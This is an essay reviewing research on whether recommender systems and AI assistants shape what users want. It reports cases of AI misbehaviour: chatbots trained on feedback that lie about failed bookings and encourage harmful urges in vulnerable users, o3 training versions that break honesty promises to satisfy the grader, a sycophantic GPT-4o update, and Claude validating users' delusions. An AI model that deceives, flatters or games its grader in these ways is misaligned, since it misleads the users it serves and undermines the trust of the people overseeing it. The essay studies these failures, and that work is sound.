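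Most of these conditions are matters of degree. Shifting gains the app 4.5 a month, so whether it is worthwhile depends on its cost. If the shift cost only 3, the app would recover that in the first month, and even a very short-sighted app would do it. If it cost 60, recovering it would take 14 months. The app also gains from learners only while they stay. If 40 percent leave each month whatever the app does, they stay for 2.5 months on average. Serving them then yields 10 and shifting them yields 9.25. But streaks may well make people stay longer, which would make shifting more profitable again.

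### How far removing a condition helps

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, analyze an algorithm that chooses posts on social media. The algorithm has an incentive to control users' opinions only if the posts affect the opinions and the changed opinions affect its score. They don't think much can be done about the first condition, so they propose removing the second. The designer would score the algorithm on the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions, instead of on actual clicks. The prediction must leave out any effect of the posts on opinions, which the designer might achieve by training the model on people who each saw only one post.

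When a system is scored by what a person currently wants, how far ahead it looks can affect whether it tries to change those wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove this for simple cases in which a person's wants can change once and can't change back. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, an optimizer that looks far enough ahead will always make the change. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100, so the system comes out ahead from the third step.

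Carroll and colleagues show that keeping a system short-sighted doesn't always stop it from changing users to increase its reward. A short horizon rules out slow methods that require giving up reward at first, but it leaves quick ones available. Clickbait, for example, brings an immediate reward and erodes users' trust in the platform later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

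Judging a system by what the user originally wanted also causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to lose interest, it will try to win him back. Similarly, an app that scores itself by a learner's original wish to master Portuguese would gain by discouraging their new love of Japanese. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that a system tied closely to people's past preferences fits them less and less well as their surroundings change.

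Serving someone's original want can even require changing it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. An assistant that judges by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him when he is miserable. So removing one of the four conditions blocks the argument that the supplier will look for wants that are easier to satisfy, but it doesn't guarantee that the supplier will leave people's wants alone.

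### Russell's claim about clicks

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument about AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he wrote that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable, so algorithms would push people toward extremes, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he made the more general and more cautious claim that a machine may gradually mold people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compared this to the way culture and propaganda lead people to comply with whoever is in power.

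Making people more predictable helps a feed here by raising its score, not by cutting costs. Suppose someone with broad interests clicks on 30 percent of what a feed shows them, and someone who cares about only one topic clicks on 50 percent. To narrow the first person's interests, the feed has to show them 50 items on that topic, and they click on only 10 percent of those. The feed loses 10 clicks, then recovers them over the next 50 items. A person who scrolls past hundreds of items a day gets through all 100 in less than a day, and the feed gains clicks from then on. If narrowing their interests takes 50,000 items instead, the feed loses 10,000 clicks and needs another 50,000 items to recover them, by which time the person may have deleted the app.

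So the claim depends on how easily a feed can change people. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell describes but doubts that existing ones did. Making people more predictable seems hard, so the gain would probably be small compared with showing them things they already like. zdgroff adds that an algorithm may introduce someone to a channel they had never heard of, which changes what they know more than what they want.

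A reader called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation in the replies. People click on extreme political content anyway, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks will show it to them, and they may become more extreme as a result. The reader guessed that training would produce the same algorithm even if extreme content didn't make people any more predictable. If so, the change in people's views isn't what raises the algorithm's score.

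This is probably the right test for want-shaping. Russell's argument gives a reason to expect that some algorithms would pass it, but doesn't show that any have. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also points out that a system may never act on an incentive, for instance if it has too little data to discover that the behavior increases its reward. Under the simpler explanation, people can still become extremists, but the remedy is different. Making the algorithm more short-sighted won't help if extreme content gets the most clicks today.

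### Selection in place of foresight

An algorithm that looks only one step ahead can still behave as if it looked further. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a simple game in which a learning program plays against its own previous move. An uncooperative move always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that learns only from its present reward should therefore be uncooperative, and ordinary programs nearly always were.

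The researchers then trained many such programs side by side, periodically replacing the worst fifth with copies of programs from the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often became cooperative, although each still learned only from its present reward. Programs that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the copying spread them, much as head office spread the salty soup recipes in the canteen example.

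This happened even when the researchers compared the programs after every round. A program that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it is already benefiting. Likewise, even a one-day trial in a canteen would favor a salty recipe that its customers have grown used to over months. Short tests are therefore a weaker safeguard than they seem, unless the people in them are new to all the designs.

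Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. They assumed that showing someone an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people use the service more or less depending on how much the top article interests them. They trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks and copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With copying, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, users' interests changed more with copying than without it if the recommenders were right more than 60 percent of the time, and less if they were right less often. This suggests that only fairly good recommenders could benefit from changing their users.

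The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change people's interests, so it can't show that real news services do this. It does show that selection can make such an effect larger without anyone planning it. The researchers also tried moving the recommenders between groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This didn't work well in the news simulation, although a similar rotation did in the simple game.

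In their model, changing who the customers are can raise a score without changing what anyone wants. Suppose the language app has 50 users who want to master Portuguese and rate it 7, and 50 who love streaks and rate it 9.5. The average is 8.25. If the app drives away the first group by making its lessons worse, the average rises to 9.5, even though none of the remaining users has changed. The total falls from 825 to 475, so this strategy works only if the company rewards average satisfaction. In the news simulation, which used accuracy as the measure, the audience usually ended up with only one type of user.

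### High scores without any change in wants

A recommender can also score well by exploiting weaknesses that users already have. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulate recommenders that pick one of 1,000 videos for each user each day. Five of each video's features, such as genre, match or miss the user's preferences, and five others, such as cliffhangers, work on the user's weaknesses. Both kinds affect whether the user watches to the end, but only a match with the user's preferences makes the video worth watching.

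A recommender that knew everything about its users and tried to maximize completed views got them to finish 77 percent of its videos. The videos' average value to users was about −2.4, where 0 means a video was worth as much as the alternative, so users would have been better off doing something else. When the recommender instead always chose the video the user would like best, users finished only 46 percent, but the average value rose to about +3.

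The recommender's starting information also mattered. One that started with information only about users' preferences did them the least harm at first, then more as it learned their weaknesses. One that started with information only about their weaknesses did the reverse. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to have information about people's irrationalities than about their values. That seems plausible, but the harm in the simulation depends on the penalty they chose for a poor match. If they had halved it, even the recommender that maximized views would have left users better off than if they hadn't watched, though still worse off than with the recommender that served their preferences.

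Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan get a similar result from a platform that is trying to make people happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, they compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In their model, each person has a thoughtful side, which decides when to stop, and an impulsive side, which sometimes goes on to the next item before the thoughtful side can decide. They call content that triggers the impulsive side "moreish".

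Suppose each item is worth 2 to a viewer while they are interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere. The viewer stays interested for five items on average. The platform can improve the content so that their interest lasts for ten items, or it can make the content harder to stop watching.

| Content | Average items watched | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
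| Original | 5 | 5 |
| Longer interest | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly moreish | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 10 | 0 |

The viewer watches ten items in both the second and last rows, but gets a value of 10 in the second and nothing in the last. If the content were any more moreish than in the last row, the viewer would be better off staying away, and viewing would drop straight from ten items to none. This might explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

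People's wants do not change in either model. Heavy use of a product that leaves people worse off is therefore not evidence that the product changed what they want. It also follows that a designer who removed every incentive to change people's wants could still build a product that exploits them.

### What sales, viewing time and ratings favor

Whether suppliers steer people toward the wants that are cheapest to satisfy depends on what the suppliers are rewarded for. Critics sometimes say they will, but this isn't quite true of the sellers Galbraith had in mind, because those sellers need people to buy things. A shop earns nothing from someone who is happy with a walk in the park, even though that want costs very little to satisfy.

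A company that makes its money from sales gains most from a want that costs little to supply, that people will pay a lot to satisfy, and that soon returns. Suppose a coffee capsule costs 10 cents to make and sells for 60 cents. A customer who wants one every day brings in about $180 a year after costs. A saucepan that costs $20 to make and sells for $50 brings in $30, and the customer may not need another for twenty years. But a seller can also profit from a want that is expensive to supply. A watchmaker earns $4,000 from a customer who wants a $5,000 watch that costs $1,000 to make, and only $20 from one who is content with a $30 watch that costs $10 to make. A company can therefore profit from raising people's standards.

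AI systems that earn money from sales would have a similar incentive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalized model gradually shifts what its users want in commercially or politically valuable directions while seeming to serve their wishes. Commercially valuable wants aren't necessarily cheap to satisfy.

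A platform rewarded for viewing time gains more from wants that are never satisfied. Someone who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow finds out in ten seconds and leaves, while someone who has come to enjoy following storms may watch for hours. A platform can even score higher on measures of activity by failing to satisfy people. Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment in which users clicked more because they had trouble finding what they were looking for.

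Ratings are different because they reward satisfaction itself, or at least the satisfaction people report. The simplest way to earn a high rating is to have users who are easily pleased. It helps if they have low standards or like flattery, since praise takes almost no effort to produce. An assistant that helps someone fix a weak essay has to find the problems and explain them without causing offense. If the writer mainly wants to hear that the essay is brilliant, the assistant only has to say so.

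Each score would lead the language app to prefer a different kind of learner:

| Score | The learner who suits the app best |
|---|---|
| Sales | Keeps buying new courses, whether or not they finish the old ones |
| Viewing time | Practices for hours and never feels they know enough |
| Ratings | Is delighted with easy lessons and frequent praise |

A user who masters Portuguese in six months and then deletes the app may give it an excellent rating, but they are a poor customer by the other two measures.

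The usual way of training AI assistants most closely resembles ratings. Carroll and colleagues compare it to judging all of a system's actions by what people want at the end, which they consider even more permissive than judging each action by what people want at the time. In their example of Bob, a system scored this way gains from influencing him even if it looks only one step ahead. They suggest that training on approval may therefore lead a model to win people over by any available means, including flattery, sounding authoritative and omitting inconvenient information. Some flattery would only exploit a liking for praise that people already have. It shapes their wants if it makes them want more praise, and training then favors models that have this effect.

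Only ratings lead suppliers to look for the wants that are easiest to satisfy, and few of the companies in the history of markets depended on ratings. Cigarette makers needed people to keep paying, and television stations needed people to keep watching. Netflix started with customers' ratings of DVDs but found that engagement, and later subscriber retention, served its business better. The history of selling is therefore good evidence about whether suppliers can change what people want, but weaker evidence about which wants an optimizer would choose for people if it needed only their approval.

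## Evidence from recommender systems and AI assistants

A system with a high score may be serving its users' wants badly without their noticing, exploiting a weakness such as a liking for praise, or changing what they want. To show that a system is changing wants, researchers have to compare what people wanted before and after it influenced them, and check that the change raised the system's score. Hardly any study of real users has done all of this. Most of the evidence is about poor service and exploitation.

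### Simulated users whose tastes can move

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated recommenders that could increase engagement by changing users' tastes. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users mostly chose items close to their tastes, with some randomness. Their choices were less random when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers also assumed that users' tastes drift toward whatever is convenient, given what they expect the recommender to show them.

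One recommender maximized engagement with the next item, and another maximized total engagement over a longer period. A third also optimized for the longer period, but the researchers penalized it for shifting users' tastes. The table shows how well each one's recommendations matched what users wanted at the time, what they had wanted originally, and what they would have come to want if they had seen items picked at random.

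| Recommender | Wants at the time | Original wants | Wants after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Far-sighted | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The far-sighted recommender did about 31 percent better than the short-sighted one when judged by what users wanted at the time, but its recommendations were worth slightly less than nothing when judged by what they had originally wanted. A company that looked only at engagement would therefore have picked the recommender that served its users' original wants worst, and its figures would have misled it in the same way as the monopolist's customer surveys. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less.

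The simulated recommender did shape what users wanted, but the researchers had designed the simulation to reward this. They acknowledged this in 2022 and added that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have on people's preferences. Studies of real users since then have only partly filled that gap.

### What a feed shows and what people say they want

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether each user would reply, retweet, linger for two minutes or engage in one of several other ways. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 users whether they wanted the tweets this method selected. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data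 service to request the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, people liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm very slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, and the algorithm's selection made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their tweets.

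The algorithm served people's existing wants about as well as sorting tweets by date would have, and did worse on politics. People may have lingered over angry posts against their better judgment, in which case the algorithm exploited a weakness. Its measure of what people wanted may also have been wrong, since a count of replies includes the irritated ones. The study provides little evidence about whether the feed had changed anyone's wants, because it covers each person's feed at only one point in time. If years of using the algorithm had given people a taste for angry tweets, that taste would already have affected their answers.

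A feed built on what people say they want might not be better for politics. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by participants' own answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the field study that comes closest to measuring a lasting change. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

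Of these users, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Switching to the algorithmic feed made their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Among those who switched, 25 percent thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching had no measurable effect on their party loyalties or their hostility to the other party.

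The other 3,759 people had already been using the algorithm, and turning it off had no detectable effect on their political views. Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence lasted because some people had followed conservative activists whose posts it showed them, and kept following them after it was turned off. This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effects when it replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed.

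That explanation is plausible, but the two groups differed from the start. X gave people the algorithmic feed by default, so most people on the chronological feed had chosen to switch to it, and they may have reacted to the algorithm differently from everyone else.

An opinion about a criminal investigation is largely a belief, but political priorities are closer to wants, so X's algorithm probably did change some people's wants. This may have been a side effect rather than a way to raise the algorithm's score. People used X more with the algorithm on, but probably because it picked more engaging posts. The experiment wasn't designed to show whether users' new political priorities made them more profitable.

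### Lasting effects that may not be in the user

Engagement can also stay high for a long time without any change in what people want. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment with a temporary content moderation campaign that a platform ran for the public good. The campaign changed what people engaged with. The recommender learned from this behavior and rearranged their feeds, and they remained more engaged after the campaign ended.

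The engagement figures alone can't show that the campaign gave people a new want, because the recommender had changed and may just have started recommending something they would have enjoyed all along. The researchers suggest that platforms could run such campaigns deliberately to find preferences that people's past behavior hasn't revealed. Some of the lasting effect on X was also in the list of accounts people followed, rather than in their preferences.

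There is very little direct evidence that recommender systems lastingly change what people want, and almost none that they do so because it raises engagement. Some findings suggest otherwise. Milli and colleagues mention studies that followed earlier suspicions that YouTube's algorithm led viewers step by step to extremist channels. These studies found that viewers often got there through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for such videos.

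The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, though. Carroll and colleagues point out in their paper on manipulation that outsiders can hardly monitor a working recommender without the company's permission, which companies seldom give because the results might embarrass them. The existing experiments lasted weeks or months, and most participants had been using the platforms for much longer. These experiments would probably have missed a change as slow as the one Bronnenberg and colleagues found in the brands people buy after moving to another state.

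### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Researchers can study an assistant more easily because they can train one themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the assistant to give more answers like those that got a thumbs up, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviors that it almost never showed at the start.

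What the chatbot learned depended on the situation. Some users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking system failed, which they couldn't see. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. These users had an ordinary want and no particular weakness, yet the chatbot served them badly and hid it.

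Other users treated the chatbot as a therapist. They told it they felt a strong urge to do something like take drugs or steal, and gave it good ratings when it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage these urges, exploiting a weakness the users had before the conversation began.

The case closest to want-shaping involved simulated users who were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It therefore gained from getting users to try something, much as the tobacco company gained from giving the student free cigarettes. But Williams and colleagues built the reward for trying it into the simulation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. No conversation lasted more than two exchanges,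 so there was no time for a habit to form.

In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2 percent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. It learned to recognize these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training would produce this behavior because encouraging a drug habit in every user would please 2 in 100 and put off the other 98, so the chatbot would get more approval by encouraging only the users who like it.

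The vulnerable users were fairly easy to identify in this experiment, because their background information hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Assistants don't get such descriptions of real people, although one that remembers months of conversations may be able to infer these traits. Language models may also be easier to please than the people they imitate. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on average satisfaction, or on a few test conversations with well-adjusted users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often rated the manipulative chatbots no worse than the original, and further safety training fixed only part of the problem.

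### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar but much milder happened in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI gives its account of the GPT-4o update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the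 company's forum, quotes an earlier explanation in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call. User approval therefore counted in the flattering model's favor both in training and in the decision to release it.

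This is decent but inconclusive evidence that rewarding a model for user approval can push it toward flattery. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once. The episode provides almost no evidence about whether a model can change what users want, because most people already like praise and the model could hardly have made them like it more within a few days.

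The episode also shows that approval doesn't always favor flattery. Once the update reached everyone, there was a public backlash, and users' feedback was one of the reasons OpenAI reversed it. The people who tried it first may have mistaken the flattery for friendliness, but it was easier to recognize once users were comparing their experiences online. If people dislike flattery when they recognize it, an assistant that depends on their approval has an incentive to flatter them less or to do it more subtly.

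### Models that side with the grader

A model may flatter people out of a habit that happened to earn approval, or because it works out what will score well and does that. The difference matters because a model of the second kind would look for new ways to please whoever scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this and ran it on unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

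The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model is guided only by its developers' wishes, the first copy should keep the promise more often than the second, whereas the opposite should happen if it is guided by the grader.

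| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions leaned toward the grader, but the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also tended to side with the grader against users and developers across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Most of these tests concerned style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In one transcript the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, but an attached note showed that a grader was rewarding even numbers. The model ignored the user's request to satisfy the grader.

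At worst, these models served their users badly to score higher, without changing what people want. But doing so would require an optimizer, and the experiment suggests that training can turn a language model into one. More encouragingly, the last column of the table shows that the late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The same tendency could therefore make a model behave well or badly, depending on what the grader rewards. A model that believed its grader rewarded users' approval would presumably seek that approval. OpenAI also gives its released models safety training, which these versions hadn't had.

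### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of flattery on people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, starting with how common it is. They gave AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models disagreed 51 percent of the time. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 reports that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

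Several of these models are now old, and Reddit votes don't settle who was right. But the models also endorsed nearly half of a set of statements in which people described doing things like deceiving or hurting someone.

In one of the experiments, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked to the critical one. They were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use the model again for similar questions.

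These figures compare a model that agreed with people unconditionally with one that disapproved unconditionally. The experiment didn't include a model that weighed both sides, which people might well have rated higher than either. The effect on how right people felt would probably also be smaller compared with a balanced model, because some of the one-point difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. So the results show that people prefer unconditional agreement to unconditional disapproval, which isn't very surprising, and that one conversation of either kind can affect what they believe about a quarrel and what they intend to do about it.

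Participants described the agreeable model with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Many of them evidently didn't notice that it was taking their side, whereas ChatGPT's users did notice in April 2025. Personal characteristics such as age, personality and attitude to AI made little difference to the effect, so a chatbot wouldn't have to find the gullible 2 percent of users for this kind of flattery to work.

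This mostly exploits wants rather than creating them. People who fall out with a friend usually still want the friend, and an assistant that talks them out of apologizing makes that want harder to satisfy. Cheng and colleagues warn that people may come to depend on models that validate them, but they measured people's stated intention to come back after a single conversation. To show that flattery creates a want for more flattery, they would have to follow people for months and see whether users of the agreeable assistant became less able to tolerate a frank one, as the restaurant owner did.

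### Conversations that people liked and sometimes regretted

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has studied how people use it outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 1.5 million conversations without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But because hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, even that rate could mean many conversations.

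In some of these, Claude agreed with users that they were prophets, or that a network of people was following them. In others, it called a user's partner toxic and told the user to leave. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users and said how many hours to wait before sending them.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, people who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but people who had acted on Claude's judgment or sent the messages it wrote gave much lower ones. Some wrote "It wasn't me" about the messages, and many said they regretted what they had done.

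This makes sense if ratings fall only when people notice that something has gone wrong. Someone who sends a message and gets a furious reply notices quickly, but someone who now wrongly believes that the neighbors are spying on them doesn't notice, and is grateful to the assistant for "opening their eyes". Ratings therefore depend heavily on when developers collect them. A user may be delighted with a message when Claude has just written it and appalled an hour after sending it, and a developer who collects only the first reaction will train the next model to write more messages like it.

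Sharma and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence on ratings. They don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Most users never rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. People who ask an assistant to confirm what they think may also be more generous raters. To get around some of these problems, the researchers tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training. Although its makers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave higher scores to answers that took judgment away from the user.

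Sharma and colleagues found that users nearly always asked for these verdicts and scripts themselves. They note that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to someone else. If so, Claude was satisfying a want that people already had, and anyone who objects has to explain why it shouldn't count. The users who later said they should have trusted their own intuition make this easier to explain, because they are judging the result by their own standards.

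### Reliance and attachment

People who have come to depend on an assistant are the most likely to have created wants. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Some worried about reaching their message limit, or kept coming back after saying that they meant to manage by themselves. Coming back in this way is a sign of a self-control problem, as with the smokers who tore up dollar bills. Other users treated the assistant as a therapist or a romantic partner, celebrated anniversaries with it, and wrote files of shared memories so that it would stay the same person from one conversation to the next. In over half of one group of such conversations, users insisted that the relationship was real and not a game.

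Nobody wanted a relationship with Claude before Claude existed, just as nobody wanted novels before there were novels, but the underlying want may be much older. About a quarter of the heavily reliant users seemed to have no working support from other people, and many of them were probably lonely or overwhelmed before they opened the app. For them, the assistant may be a poor or fairly good substitute for something they already wanted.

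It would be more worrying if using the assistant made people less interested in friends or less confident about deciding things alone. Heavily reliant users often dismissed therapy, family or other support as inadequate. But Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether these users already felt that way before they started talking to Claude.

Signs of vulnerability, reliance and attachment became more common in the rated conversations during 2025. The assistant could have been creating demand for itself. People could also have become more willing to tell an AI about their troubles, or improved models could have left users with fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so that these conversations made up more of the ratings. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations. To do so, they would need to follow the same people from their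 first conversations onward and find out whom they turn to when the assistant isn't available.

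## How far the market precedent carries over to AI

Most sellers can do little to change what a particular customer wants. Hayek thought this was because rivals pull the customer in other directions and because friends and neighbors set a different example. Mass persuasion is also expensive and, judging by the evidence on advertising, usually weak. Customers can also leave and warn others, and a few have sued and won. It is less clear how well these restraints work on an AI assistant that someone consults every day about their work, health and quarrels.

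### Rival assistants

Hayek's consumer chooses among competing offers, but someone who asks an assistant whether to quit their job usually gets only one answer, and rival companies don't know about the conversation. If the assistant remembers two years of such conversations, switching to another means losing that history. So rivals probably have the most influence when people first choose an assistant.

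Competition may still protect users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Each system aims to help the patient but also favors its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each system rates its sponsor's drug 2 points too high. The average of their ratings is 1 point too high for both drugs, so it still ranks them correctly. Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted average of the systems' aims matches the user's in this way, competition can serve the user about as well as a single system that fully shared the user's aims. They get a similar result for a user who tries every system and then signs up with the best one.

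But the patient might be better off with no drug at all. Both systems overrate drugs compared with doing nothing, and so does their average. A third system, sponsored by an insurer that would rather not pay for drugs, could offset this bias. Competition can therefore correct biases that differ between suppliers, but not a bias they all share. Developers who train assistants on user approval share a bias toward pleasing users, just as rival detergent makers all tell people that white laundry matters.

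Personalization doesn't necessarily make this worse. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many users with different aims. Under a similar condition, personalized assistants can serve every user well even if no company shares any user's aims. But the original proof takes the user's aims as fixed, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes them.

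Whether competition restrains flattery also depends on how much flattery people want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled assistants, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. The agreeable assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. A company could do well by selling flattery, though another could sell frankness to many of the rest.

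Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less demand for sycophancy. They had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, with help from an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one, or no chatbot. People found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

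The two results are compatible because the ordinary chatbot was already rather agreeable, giving 63 percent more arguments for what people were leaning toward than against it. People may like about as much agreement as they now get, in which case competition would keep flattery from growing but wouldn't remove it. If people instead get used to agreement as they get used to salt, and come to want more, competing companies would probably supply it.

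### Friends and neighbors

An OpenAI update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, who could compare their experiences because so many had the same model. A personalized assistant might flatter one person and frighten another, and neither would see the other's conversations. A user's friends might notice that a quarrel had dragged on for months without guessing that the assistant had anything to do with it. Privacy also has an advantage, since people can't pick up a want from someone else if they never see it.

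An assistant may also compete with friends directly. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who discussed a personal problem with an agreeable assistant felt less need to talk it over with someone close to them than people who used a neutral one. They also expected to work harder to make that person understand. If people don't tell their friends about a problem, those friends can hardly correct bad advice about it.

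The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who had an AI talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships and habits. Users of the agreeable assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. Their friends may have seemed slightly worse by comparison, much as an advertisement can make people embarrassed by their old phone.

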